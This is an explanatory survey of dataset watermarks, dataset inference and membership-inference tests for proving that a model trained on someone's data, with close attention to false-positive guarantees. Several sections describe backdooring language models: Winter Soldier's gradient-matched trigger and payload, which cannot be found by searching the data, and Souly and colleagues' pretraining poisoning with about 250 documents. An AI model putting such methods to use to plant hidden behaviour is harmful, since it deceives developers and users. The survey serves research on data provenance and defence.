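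The binomial calculation can give false positives, however, because the owner's prompts are themselves marked text. A model that repeats phrases from a prompt also repeats the green tokens in them, even if it was never trained on marked text. When Sander and colleagues did not correct for this, a model that had seen no marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. They corrected it by scoring each combination of tokens only once and leaving out any whose preceding pair was already in the prompt. The average then rose to 0.42 when they scored answers and 0.46 when they scored predictions, close to the 0.5 expected of an unmarked model.

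*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another way the test can flag a model that never trained on the marked text. A model that writes much like the one that produced the text may prefer green tokens more often than chance when it reads that text, which the paper attributes to selection bias. So even with a formula for the null distribution, it makes sense to run the test on models that certainly did not see the data.

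Later work has found the same kind of transfer in other settings. In *TextSeal* (2026), three marking schemes carried over when a 3-billion-parameter model learned from mathematical solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter model. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) shows that a student model can pick up a mark from numerical scores alone, without seeing any marked text. The mark appeared in both the form of the student's answers and how it solved problems.

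### One public version and several private ones

A newspaper or the creator of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) can use the green-list scheme by having a language model rephrase the text. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) do this several times for each document, with a different key each time. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. A model that trained on the public version should predict it better than the private ones, which have the same meaning but slightly different wording.

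The test uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, calculated from the average loss per token. For each document, the owner takes the perplexity of the public version and subtracts the average perplexity of the private versions. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is below zero. Like Wei and colleagues' test, it needs token probabilities.

Rastogi and colleagues further trained Pythia 1B, a billion-parameter model, on 6.7 billion tokens that included four rephrased benchmarks. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001 percent of the data. The p-values were between 7 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁶. Rephrasing without green lists gave values between 0.02 and 0.001, so marking the words lowered the p-values by a factor of 18 to 210. The rephrased questions also remained usable as a benchmark. For example, the small model Gemma-2 2B scored 52.7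 on the original trivia benchmark, 51.9 on the rephrased questions and 23.6 on questions containing Wei and colleagues' lookalikes.

The random choice of keys supports this test less firmly than it supports the coin test. If the owner used a fresh key for every document, each document would be a separate coin flip. But if one key marks the whole public version, a model that happens to favour that key's green words will favour the public version of every document, and the t-test will falsely indicate training.

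Rastogi and colleagues ran two controls. They tested a Pythia model that had not seen the marked data, and they tested the trained model on new documents marked with the same public keys. The twelve p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.73, which is what a valid test should produce, though twelve tests is a small sample.

Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) designed SPECTRA, the method in *Perturb Your Data*, to widen the gap between trained and untrained models. It generates ten paraphrases of each document and uses a separate scoring model to measure how surprising the least likely tokens in each paraphrase are. The owner usually publishes a paraphrase that scores close to the original. Later, for each document, the owner divides the published version's score by the original's, once using the suspect model and once using the scoring model, and compares the two sets of ratios with a paired t-test.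 The scoring model stands in for the suspect model as it was before training.

They tested both methods on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, using 500 documents from each source and 5 billion tokens of other text. The table gives p-values for the model before and after training on the marked data.

| Source | STAMP, trained | STAMP, untrained | SPECTRA, trained | SPECTRA, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
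| PubMed abstracts | 0.01 | 0.48 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.03 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.02 |
| Hacker News | 0.0007 | 0.15 | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.59 |
| PeS2o papers | 0.15 | 0.46 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 |

SPECTRA separates the two models much better, but its p-values are not valid. Three of the four tests on the untrained model give a result below 0.05, which would happen in only about one in 2,000 sets of four valid tests. Shetty and colleagues set their threshold at 10⁻⁴ because of the legal consequences of a wrong accusation. That threshold avoids a false alarm here, but because the p-values are not valid, it does not imply a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

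The null hypothesis assumes that the scoring model and a suspect model that wasn't trained on the text react to paraphrasing in the same way, but the owner's random choices can't ensure this. When Shetty and colleagues published a randomly chosen paraphrase instead of one with a similar score, the untrained model got a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on Wikipedia, which would have counted as proof of training. Choosing the paraphrases carefully reduces this bias, but the remaining bias could differ between suspect models.

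### Tests that need only the model's answers

Li and colleagues' own mark works on a chatbot that returns only text. They scatter invisible Unicode characters between the words of a document. Some of the characters form a "cue" and the rest form a "reply", and a model fine-tuned on such documents learns to follow the cue with the reply. The owner prompts the model with a passage containing the cue and checks whether the answer contains the reply.

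To limit false positives, a trusted third party issues a set of possible marks. The owner picks one at random, records the choice and publishes documents containing that mark. At the audit, the owner tests all the marks in the same way and accuses the trainer only if the planted one produces the most replies. With 100 possible marks, a trainer who had not used the documents would be accused at most one time in 100.

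Li and colleagues tested five marks on each pairing of two 7-billion-parameter models with three collections of text, usually with 40 marked documents out of 1,000. They report detecting 29 of the 30 marks (96.7 percent), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to almost 100 percent. Marks they had not planted produced no replies in more than 100,000 prompts, which shows that a reply hardly ever appears by accident. But those prompts all went to a handful of models, so the formal guarantee is still the one in 100 that comes from the random draw. They acknowledge that a trainer who knows about the method can simply delete the invisible characters. They say that marks made of invented facts offer a similar guarantee from text alone, but they object to adding false statements to someone's work.

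In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) make small edits to a text that keep its meaning but make randomly selected pairs of words appear together more often. The text's owner then looks for the same pairs in the suspect model's output. Huang et al. prove a limit on false positives and report p-values below 0.01 across four models and three datasets. The method still worked when marked text made up less than 5 percent of the fine-tuning tokens.

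*Leave No TRACE* (2025) uses SynthID-Text, a scheme that chooses each token through a knockout tournament scored by secret functions. The owner rewrites the dataset with this scheme, then measures how often the tokens in the suspect model's answers would have won.

These methods mark many documents, so they don't help someone who has contributed only a few emails or posts to a huge dataset. *SLIM* (Wu and Cao, 2026) addresses this case by planting many versions of one passage, with openings that mean the same thing but continuations on different subjects. The model then has no settled way to continue from that opening. The owner prompts the model with the opening 60 times and compares how much the next three words vary with how much they vary when the prompt stops three words earlier.

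Wu and Cao can compare the result with that of the original model before fine-tuning, if that model is available. Otherwise, they set the threshold two standard deviations from the average score of 60 unmarked passages. This would wrongly flag about 5 percent of unmarked passages if the scores followed a normal distribution. They tried the test on only three marked passages, each planted in 64 versions, and it detected all three. A test that detected just 40 percent of marked passages would still detect all three about one time in sixteen.

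### Secret responses that never appear in the data

A trainer who inspects the data carefully can find Li and colleagues' cues and replies, because they are in the documents. The trainer can't find the noise-picture keys in *Data Taggants* this way, because Bouaziz and colleagues never put them in the dataset. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to text.

The method is called gradient matching. Each training example pushes a model's weights in a particular direction, called the gradient. The owner trains a model and calculates the gradient for the secret prompt and response. A search program then looks for other examples that push the weights in nearly the same direction, and the owner adds these to the dataset. A model trained on them changes much as if it had been trained on the secret pair.

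In *Data Taggants*, models trained with one altered image in a thousand matched an average of 8.75 of the ten keys. The average fell to 0.5 with one in ten thousand and to zero with one in a hundred thousand. The paper reports a combined p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the highest rate, but this pools four separately trained models, and an owner usually has only one suspect model. Eight matches in a single model give a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

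Pooling is also questionable here because the tests were not independent. All four models were tested with the same ten keys, so if one model matched some of them by chance, the others might well do the same.

A smaller problem is that the researchers drew twenty keys and kept the ten on which their search had worked best. An innocent model might resemble the owner's and so match the chosen keys slightly more often than chance. But any key it matches among the ten is also among the original twenty, so the most cautious count uses all twenty. The probability of eight matches in twenty is still only about 10⁻¹¹.

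The mark transferred less well between different kinds of network. When the owner prepared it on a ResNet-18 and the trainer used a newer design, the vision transformer, and altered the images differently during training, the models matched at most one key in ten on average. An unmarked model would match at least one key about 10 percent of the time.

For text, the owner draws the tokens of the secret response at random from the whole vocabulary. To test a model, the owner gives it the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's most likely predictions at that point. Bouaziz and colleagues used a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens and checked up to the top 20 predictions. For an unmarked model, the probability of a match is therefore

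*q* = 20/49,136 ≈ 0.0004

for each token, whatever the model predicts. With 20 secret tokens, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value for *m* matches is

P(at least *m*) = Σ C(20, *j*) *q*ʲ (1 − *q*)²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *m* to 20,

where C(20, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* tokens out of 20. An unmarked model would average 0.008 matches. One match has a p-value of 0.008 and two have 0.00003. For twelve, the first term of the sum is almost the whole answer: C(20, 12) is 125,970 and *q*¹² is about 2 × 10⁻⁴¹, so the p-value is about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. The owner can be certain even though the model missed eight of the tokens.

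Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Planted text made up less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens. With four secret prompts, each with a five-token response, the test on the largest model gave a p-value of 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵, which corresponds to about 17 matches out of 20. That model scored about the same as an unmarked model on standard benchmarks.

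The number of secret tokens limits how strong the evidence can be. In another experiment, the four responses had one token each, and the best p-value was about 10⁻¹⁴, roughly what four matches out of four would give. Such small tests can also make differences look larger than they are. Bouaziz and colleagues report that text prepared on larger models works better against a 135-million-parameter model, with p-values of 8 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the three preparing models, from smallest to largest. By the binomial formula, these correspond to one, two and three matches out of four. A difference of two tokens is little evidence that larger models produce better marks, though they may well do so.

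To check for the mark, the owner needs the model's top predictions, which some commercial interfaces provide, but not its weights or its full list of probabilities. Preparing the mark is harder because the owner must first train a language model and know which tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) the trainer will use. Nobody has shown that the mark works with a different tokenizer. The planted text is also gibberish, and an ordinary text-quality filter flagged all of it, so a trainer could remove the mark without knowing it was there.

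*Winter Soldier* presents the method as both an attack and a proof of ownership. Its subtitle calls the method "backdooring language models", while its abstract offers it as a way to protect a dataset and trace its use. In backdoor terms, the secret prompt is the trigger and the secret response is the payload. As expected of a backdoored model, the marked model gave the response to the secret prompt but not to ordinary prompts, random characters or other random tokens.

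The owner's payload is a random string, which makes it harmless and makes the p-value easy to calculate. An attacker would instead choose a payload for its effect. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try this, but they warn that others could use the method to plant harmful behaviour. A search of the training data would find neither the trigger nor the payload. The owner can reveal the implant with only the four prompts, but in these experiments a prompt could be 256 random tokens long, far too long for anyone else to guess.

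## Dataset inference and what a false-positive guarantee needs

Owners have to mark a dataset before publishing it, and dataset inference is meant for those who didn't. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) compares how a suspect image classifier responds to the owner's images and to similar images from outside the owner's dataset. If the model is noticeably more confident on the owner's images, it probably learned from them.

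Dataset inference leaves the data unaltered, so it involves no poisoning and the model carries no implant. It still belongs in a comparison with data marks because the tester holds a secret. The secret is the dataset itself, so only the owner knows which images to try. But the owner did not draw that secret at random from a set of alternatives, and without such a draw it is very hard to say how often the test flags an innocent model.

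### Distance from the boundary

A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each class. An image's margin is its distance from the edge of its region, or how much the image has to change before the model changes its answer. Training tends to push these edges away from the training images, so those images have slightly wider margins than new ones.

An owner with the model's weights can search for the smallest change to an image that makes the model predict a different class, and repeat this for each of the other classes. An owner who sees only the predicted labels can use Blind Walk, which adds noise to an image step by step in a random direction until the label changes. Thirty walks per image give thirty distances, and testing 100 images takes fewer than 30,000 queries.

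The owner then trains a small network to turn the distances into a single score, using distances from their own model because they know which images it was trained on. Finally, the owner measures the distances in the suspect model, scores them with the same network, and uses a t-test to check whether the average scores of the private and comparison images differ.

### Why many weak signals add up

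Maini, Yaghini and Papernot use a toy classifier to explain why many images are needed. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two lists of numbers. The first list is *y* times a fixed list *u*, so it reveals the label. The second list, *z*, contains *D* random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², unrelated to the label. The classifier multiplies every number by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total.

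The weights start at zero. Training goes through the *m* examples once, each time adding *y* times the example to the weights. At the end, the weights for the random numbers are

*w* = *y*₁*z*₁ + *y*₂*z*₂ + … + *y*ₘ*z*ₘ

and the margin of any example is

*m*‖*u*‖² + *y*(*w* · *z*)

The term *m*‖*u*‖² is the same for every example. For a new example, *y*(*w* · *z*) is zero on average, because *z* is independent of *w*. For a training example, *w* contains *yz*, so the product contains *z* · *z*, which is *D*σ² on average. Memorising the noise therefore widens the margin of each training example by about *D*σ².

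The other training examples also contribute to *w*, which makes the margin vary between examples with a standard deviation of about σ²√(*mD*). A training example's advantage is therefore only √(*D*/*m*) standard deviations, or 0.13 with the paper's figures of *D* = 900 and *m* = 50,000.

The paper gives the probability of judging a single example correctly as Φ(√(*D*/2*m*)), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. This comes to 0.538, but the paper prints 0.526. Strictly, the formula gives the chance that a training example has a wider margin than a new one. The printed figure may come from comparing one example with a fixed threshold, which would succeed about 52.7 percent of the time. Both probabilities are only slightly better than guessing.

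Averaging over *k* examples leaves the advantage unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √*k*. If the owner averages over all 50,000 training examples and 50,000 new ones, the chance of a wrong decision is about 10⁻²⁶ by the paper's estimate.

An owner would rather not use all 50,000 examples, because every query shows a private one to the suspect. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calculates the chance of a false accusation when the owner reveals only *k* examples as Φ(−√(*kD*/8*m*)). With the same figures, that is 44 percent for 10 examples and 37 percent for 50. The toy classifier shows why pooling examples helps, but it can't explain success with ten images, which requires a real network to memorise each image far more strongly than the toy does.

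### Ten images and an innocent model

Real networks apparently carry detectable traces of their training data. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot revealed ten CIFAR-10 images and used only the predicted labels. They got p-values of about 10⁻¹⁰ for a model of a different design trained on the owner's data, 10⁻²⁷ for a fine-tuned copy of the owner's model, and 10⁻⁴ for copies made by querying the owner's model. On CIFAR-100, copies made by querying gave a p-value of about 0.1, which is not significant. Across four image datasets, they claim more than 99 percent confidence after revealing 50 images.

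That confidence assumes that an innocent model would give similar results on the private images and the comparison images. As in the backdoor t-test of Li, Zhu and colleagues, the randomness comes from the choice of images, so the p-value doesn't account for differences between the two collections. The main results include one independent model for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, and the test flagged neither. Sablayrolles and colleagues also had only two clean models, but they used them only to check a formula they already had for the null distribution.

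Szyller and colleagues noticed that the CIFAR-10 control was too easy. The independent model had trained on the same images that served as the comparison set, so it would have wide margins on them, and the owner's images would not stand out.

They therefore simulated a dispute that an honest company might face. They randomly split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves of 25,000, gave one to the owner and the other to an independent party, and used the official test images for comparison. With ten images revealed, the original code gave an average p-value of around 10⁻¹⁸ for the owner's own model and around 10⁻⁸ for the independent party's model. On CIFAR-100, the independent party's model got about 0.01. Revealing more images strengthened the false accusation. Neither giving the scoring network more training data nor making it larger prevented the false accusation.

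Szyller and colleagues argue that networks trained on the same kind of data have similar margins everywhere, so the test cannot tell them apart. That would explain why both models get the same result, but not why that result is positive. The independent model had seen neither the owner's images nor the comparison images, so its margins should have been similar on both sets if the sets were alike. The sets must have differed in some way, perhaps because CIFAR-10's training and test images differ or because the code processed them differently. An owner in a real dispute would struggle to rule out such a difference, even with a benchmark as well known as this one.

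The test can also miss a thief. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the owner's data with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model. This makes the model's answers harder to change with noise. The average p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. The thief would have to accept lower accuracy, which fell from 92 to 86 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 73 to 60 percent on CIFAR-100.

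### From images to language models

Language models have no class boundaries to measure, but researchers had already developed many methods, called membership inference attacks, for guessing whether a model was trained on a particular passage. The simplest treats a low loss on the passage as a sign that the model was trained on it. Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens in the passage, so that predictable text isn't mistaken for training data. Others compare the model's loss on the passage with its loss on a slightly altered version, or with another model's loss on the same passage.

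Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, found that these attacks were less successful than they had appeared. A common test set used Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as the passages a model had seen and later articles as those it hadn't. On this test set, Min-K% ranked a seen passage above an unseen one about 70 percent of the time. On Wikipedia passages from the Pile, where the unseen passages were ones the Pile's makers had set aside for validation, the rate fell to about 50 percent, which is chance.

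They confirmed the problem by replacing the older articles with validation passages and keeping the articles from after 2023. The model had not been trained on either set, but Min-K% still reached about 70 percent, which showed that it had been detecting the age of the articles.

Their own method combines 52 such scores. The owner supplies passages that the developer may have used and comparison passages that the developer cannot have seen. A linear regression trained on half of each set learns which scores are useful for that kind of text. A t-test on the other half checks whether the combined scores differ between the two sets.

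Maini and colleagues tested dataset inference on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the Pile. With 1,000 passages from the training set and 1,000 from the validation set, the p-values for the largest model were below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile, and many were below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 passages were enough. As a control, they compared two halves of the validation passages, and every p-value was above 0.5.

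This control is weaker than it looks. Each reported p-value combines ten tests on different random splits, using the formula

*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₀)

Ten p-values of 0.5 combine to 0.999, and even ten of 0.1 combine to 0.65. The formula is conservative, which favors the accused but would also hide a mild bias in the individual tests.

A bigger limitation is that the Pile is already divided into training and validation sets that are alike. In a dispute, the owner has to find comparison text that never leaked and that matches the published text in subject, style, quality and date. Maini and colleagues call this requirement the method's central limitation and suggest using unpublished drafts. The requirement is hard to meet, because a difference of a few years in date was enough to produce a convincing false result, and an editor's corrections might be enough too.

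### The missing control

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that better attacks won't solve this. To measure the false positive rate, someone would have to retrain the model many times without the disputed data and count how often the test still came back positive. An outsider has only one model, doesn't know the rest of its training data, and could not afford to train another.

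An owner cannot establish the test's false positive rate for one text by trying it on others. Suppose half of all models not trained on a certain article would still predict it well, but none would predict any other unseen article well. A test that accuses the developer whenever the loss is low would have a false positive rate of 50 percent for that article, but an owner who measured the rate on other unseen articles would get zero.

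Choosing closely matched texts helps only a little. Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from the month before a model's cutoff date with papers from the month after, to make the two groups hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues point out that this works only for text from around the cutoff. The developer might also have downloaded arXiv a year earlier. The model would then have been trained on neither group, and the test would detect nothing even if the developer had used thousands of older papers.

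Drafts have a problem that matching can't fix, because publishing a text changes the rest of the internet. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so the book could just as well have been about Leo Osborne. If a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the training data, the model will still assign the published text a higher probability than the Leo Osborne version, because it has learned about Harry Potter from reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites. To find out how a model not trained on the books would score the Leo Osborne version if that had been published instead, someone would have to rewrite those pages too and retrain the model.

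Their solution is to put the randomness in the data, as Wei and colleagues did with random strings. If a newspaper adds one of *N* possible numbers to an article at random, and accuses the developer only if the suspect model's loss on that number is among the *k* lowest, then

false positive rate ≤ *k*/*N*

For any model that didn't train on the newspaper's number, at most *k* of the *N* possible numbers can be among the model's *k* lowest. The newspaper drew its number at random, and the draw had no effect on the model, so the chance that it drew one of those *k* is at most *k*/*N*. This proves the bound for every such model, so nobody needs to know how the developer trained this one. The numbers that the newspaper could have drawn but didn't are the control group.

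The coin test and the secret directions of radioactive data both rely on a random choice. Dataset inference has no equivalent, since Rowling did not really draw a name from a list and a photographer doesn't choose at random which photographs to take.

Even marks must meet the condition that the draw had no effect on the model. A string hidden in a web page's code is unlikely to spread to other sites. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarked text as sound proof, but a website that quotes a watermarked newspaper article copies its biased word choice. A model could pick up the mark from such quotations even if its developer never used the newspaper's own pages.

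They accept one kind of proof that needs no planted data. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word, chance is not a credible explanation, because so many other continuations were plausible.

### Generated comparison data

Some researchers have tried to fix dataset inference by generating the comparison data, as in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025). Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* to estimate what share of a collection of images a developer used to train an image generator.

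They use a different kind of generator to paraphrase each of the owner's images, which produces a similar image that the suspect model has not seen. Generated images contain faint artefacts that photographs lack, and these could distinguish the paraphrases from the originals. To give both sets similar artefacts, they also pass the originals through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. They then collect membership scores from the suspect model for both sets and estimate what mixture of used and unused images would best explain the scores for the owner's set.

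With 1,000 images, this took about 43 minutes on one processor. An earlier method that trains imitations of the suspect model would have needed more than 1,500 hours. For one generator, the best statistical method's estimates were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points, so if the developer had used half of the images, a typical estimate might be 44 or 56 percent. For the one diffusion model in the study, the average error was between 22 and 28 percentage points.

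Without the autoencoder, the method overestimated the share of the data the developer had used when that share was small. Łapacz and colleagues report that autoencoding largely corrects this, but it also increased their average error in 15 of 20 comparisons. The increase was usually small but was larger for the diffusion model.

They also didn't test the case of an innocent developer, who had used none of the images, on the grounds that dataset inference already handles it. But standard dataset inference needs the held-out images that the new method was meant to do without. These experiments don't show how often an innocent developer would get an estimate of, say, 10 percent.

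### Marks that respond to the wrong owner

A random key makes a false-positive guarantee possible, but many data marks don't use the key in a way that provides one. *DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 image marks under common conditions, ten for classifiers and fifteen for image generators.

For each mark, the researchers set a threshold that flags 5 percent of test images on a model without the mark, then measured how many images it flags on a marked model. They also simulated several owners who use the same kind of mark with different triggers. They kept the data of one further owner, who also had a trigger, out of the training set, so that owner's test should flag about 5 percent of images. The table gives the percentages for five of the classifier marks and five of the generator marks.

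| Mark | Model type | Five owners in training: those owners | Five owners in training: unrelated owner | One owner in training: unrelated owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted backdoor | Classifier | 87.5 | 84.7 | 6.9 |
| Label-consistent backdoor | Classifier | 71.6 | 13.2 | 8.9 |
| Warped images (WaNet) | Classifier | 96.1 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Li, Zhu and colleagues' backdoor | Classifier | 92.8 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
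| Radioactive data | Classifier | 14.4 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| EnTruth | Generator | 59.6 | 54.7 | 6.7 |
| Wavelet pattern (DwtWM) | Generator | 41.7 | 44.7 | 6.5 |
| Adversarial pattern (AdvWM) | Generator | 90.4 | 43.3 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise (GaussWM) | Generator | 66.3 | 32.7 | 9.1 |
| Warped images (DiagnoB) | Generator | 98.5 | 14.7 | 0.7 |

These are shares of images, and an accusation would pool many images, so even the smaller excesses are serious. If a test pools 150 images and is designed for a 5 percent flag rate on an innocent model, the expected count is about 7.5 flags. A rate of 13.2 percent gives about 20, which is more than four standard deviations above the expected count.

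The untargeted backdoor, which scatters a model's predictions, had passed Li, Bai and colleagues' own controls, but those involved only one owner. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model trained on several owners' patterns learns what the patterns have in common, so an unfamiliar pattern also scatters its predictions. In the generator marks, different owners use different trigger words but put the same signal in their images, so each additional owner gives the model more training on that signal.

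The 5 percent threshold came from models without any marks, and a model trained on many other owners' marked data behaves differently. An owner could avoid this error by drawing many alternative patterns, testing them all on the suspect model and ranking the real pattern among them. For the untargeted backdoor, the alternatives would scatter the predictions almost as much as the real pattern, so an unrelated owner's pattern wouldn't stand out and that owner wouldn't accuse the developer. But the patterns of owners whose data the developer did use would hardly stand out either. Ranking therefore protects an innocent developer but makes real use harder to detect, which is the right tradeoff for an accusation.

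Mixing different kinds of mark removed most of the problem but created a new one. When five owners each used a different mark, the test for Sleeper Agent, a backdoor that keeps all labels correct, flagged 34.5 percent of images for the unrelated owner and 0.1 percent for the owner whose data was in the training set.

In *Unshaken by Weak Embedding*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a newer mark with better-looking control results. They give marked images one of two labels in a ratio of 2 to 8, then test whether the suspect model's predictions for marked images fall in those two classes, or in that ratio. With 1 percent of the images marked, wrong triggers and unmarked models gave p-values of 0.99 or 1. The untargeted backdoor passed the same controls before anyone tried it with several owners. The test also reports the smaller of its two p-values, which could double its false positive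 rate from 5 to 10 percent.

DWBench also found that many marks fail at low doses. On CIFAR-10, nine of the ten classifier marks led to the right decision in all five runs when 1 percent of the images were marked, but seven of the ten failed in every run when only 0.1 percent were. Two marks still worked in every run with only five marked images. One of them, Li, Zhu and colleagues' backdoor, flagged 93 percent of images at the highest dose of 5,000 marked images and 89 percent at five. That drop is surprisingly small for a thousandfold reduction in dose, and someone should replicate the result.

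Pooling helped some of the weaker marks. Three of the marks that succeeded at the 1 percent dose flagged only 8 or 9 percent of individual images, barely more than on an unmarked model. The marks worked less well on other networks, and five of the ten failed at that dose on a vision transformer.

Marks for image generators needed far more data. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 833 pictures of Pokémon, eight of the ten marks that give a yes-or-no answer worked in every run with half of the pictures marked, and five did with a tenth marked. None worked with 2 percent marked. Five other marks are designed to carry a longer message, and only one of those worked even with every picture marked.

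The classifier marks were fairly robust to tampering with the model's output. Adding heavy noise cut the share of flagged images from 91 to 68 percent for the untargeted backdoor and from 94 to 86 percent for Li, Zhu and colleagues' mark. The generator marks varied much more in robustness. When every picture was marked, cropping reduced EnTruth from 100 percent to zero, and rebuilding the images with an autoencoder reduced DiagnoB from 100 to 19 percent. AdvWM stayed at about 97 percent or higher under all eight attacks.

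Marks can also interfere with each other. Li, Zhu and colleagues' backdoor flagged 91 percent of images if someone added Sleeper Agent to the dataset before it, but only 6 percent if they added Sleeper Agent afterwards. In generators, detection was stronger with some pairs of marks than with either mark alone. Ren and colleagues suspect that one mark's signal can contain another's, in which case an owner might be detecting somebody else's mark.

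### Alternatives for an auditor

A valid false positive rate needs a known set of alternatives that someone could have planted but didn't. An owner who draws a key at random knows which other keys were possible, but an auditor looking for a stranger's backdoor doesn't know which other triggers the attacker might have used. The attacker may also have chosen the trigger for its meaning rather than at random.

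An auditor who finds a suspicious phrase could still compare it with random phrases, but the *k*/*N* rule would not apply. The rule requires the phrase to be chosen independently of the model, but the auditor chose this one because of its effect on the model. A long enough search will find a phrase with an unusually strong effect in any model.

The auditor can instead compare the suspect model with *n* clean models made in the same way, using a test that gives each model a score. If the suspect is also clean, it has a one in *n* + 1 chance of getting the highest score. Khilar's auditor has five ordinary fine-tunes, so the chance is one in six, or about 17 percent. To get down to 1 percent by ranking alone, the auditor would need 99 clean models. To reach 1 percent with fewer, the auditor has to make an assumption about the null distribution, such as that the scores are normally distributed.

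The clean models must also resemble the suspect in every way that affects the score. Dataset inference has the same requirement for its comparison texts, and a difference in date was enough to produce a false result. Innocent differences between two models include the training data, the number of training steps and the learning rate, and an outside auditor may know none of these.

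## How much planted data is enough, and whether later training removes it

Two of the owner's results can also help an auditor because they concern the training itself. One is how much planted data a model needs to learn an implant, and the other is how long the implant lasts.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

Researchers used to state the amount of planted data in an attack on a language model as a share of the model's training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1 percent of the data. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that comes to about 150,000 documents of 1,700 tokens each.

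Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as training sets grow. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the amount of text. They ran each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

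The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the text the model then wrote. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

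The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues changed the payload. They continued training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters so that three Latin words would make it switch from English to German. The backdoor worked about equally well after the same number of poisoned examples, whether they made up 0.1 percent of the data or 5 percent. In fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch to German more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate made a bigger difference than the amount of clean data. The number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at a sixteenth of that rate.

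These are simple payloads, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. A backdoor that makes an agent take particular actions in particular circumstances might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not put the models they backdoored in pretraining through the full post-training that a commercial assistant gets, so the figure of 250 applies only to pretraining and does not show whether a backdoor would remain in the version people use.

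### Marks and attacks side by side

The closest equivalent among data marks is in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted documents about invented things, such as Heritage Pie, described as a traditional Argentine dessert made with pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model suggested the name and a list of plausible values for each attribute, and the researchers picked one value from each list at random. As in the test for random strings, they compared the planted version with alternatives, in this case 1,000 versions that name other countries and ingredients. A Z-score below −1.7 corresponds to a false positive rate of about 5 percent.

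In models with 160 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, 256 documents were enough to pass that threshold, whether each was 100 or 500 tokens long. The table compares this result with Souly and colleagues' attacks and some of the marks from earlier sections.

| Implant | Stage of training | Model | Share of data | Number planted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark: fictitious facts (Cui and colleagues) | Pretraining | 160 million parameters | About 0.05% of tokens | 256 documents | Z-score below −1.7 |
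| Mark: accidental hashes (Wei and colleagues) | Pretraining | 176 billion parameters | Not reported | About 90 copies | Z-score below −2 |
| Mark: secret responses (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Pretraining | 1.4 billion parameters | Under 0.005% of tokens | Not reported | p ≈ 10⁻⁵⁵ |
| Mark: invisible cues (Li, Eichler and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 7 billion parameters | 4% of documents | 40 documents | 29 of 30 marks detected |
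| Mark: radioactive images (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | From scratch | ResNet-18 | 1% of images | About 12,800 images | p ≈ 10⁻⁵ |
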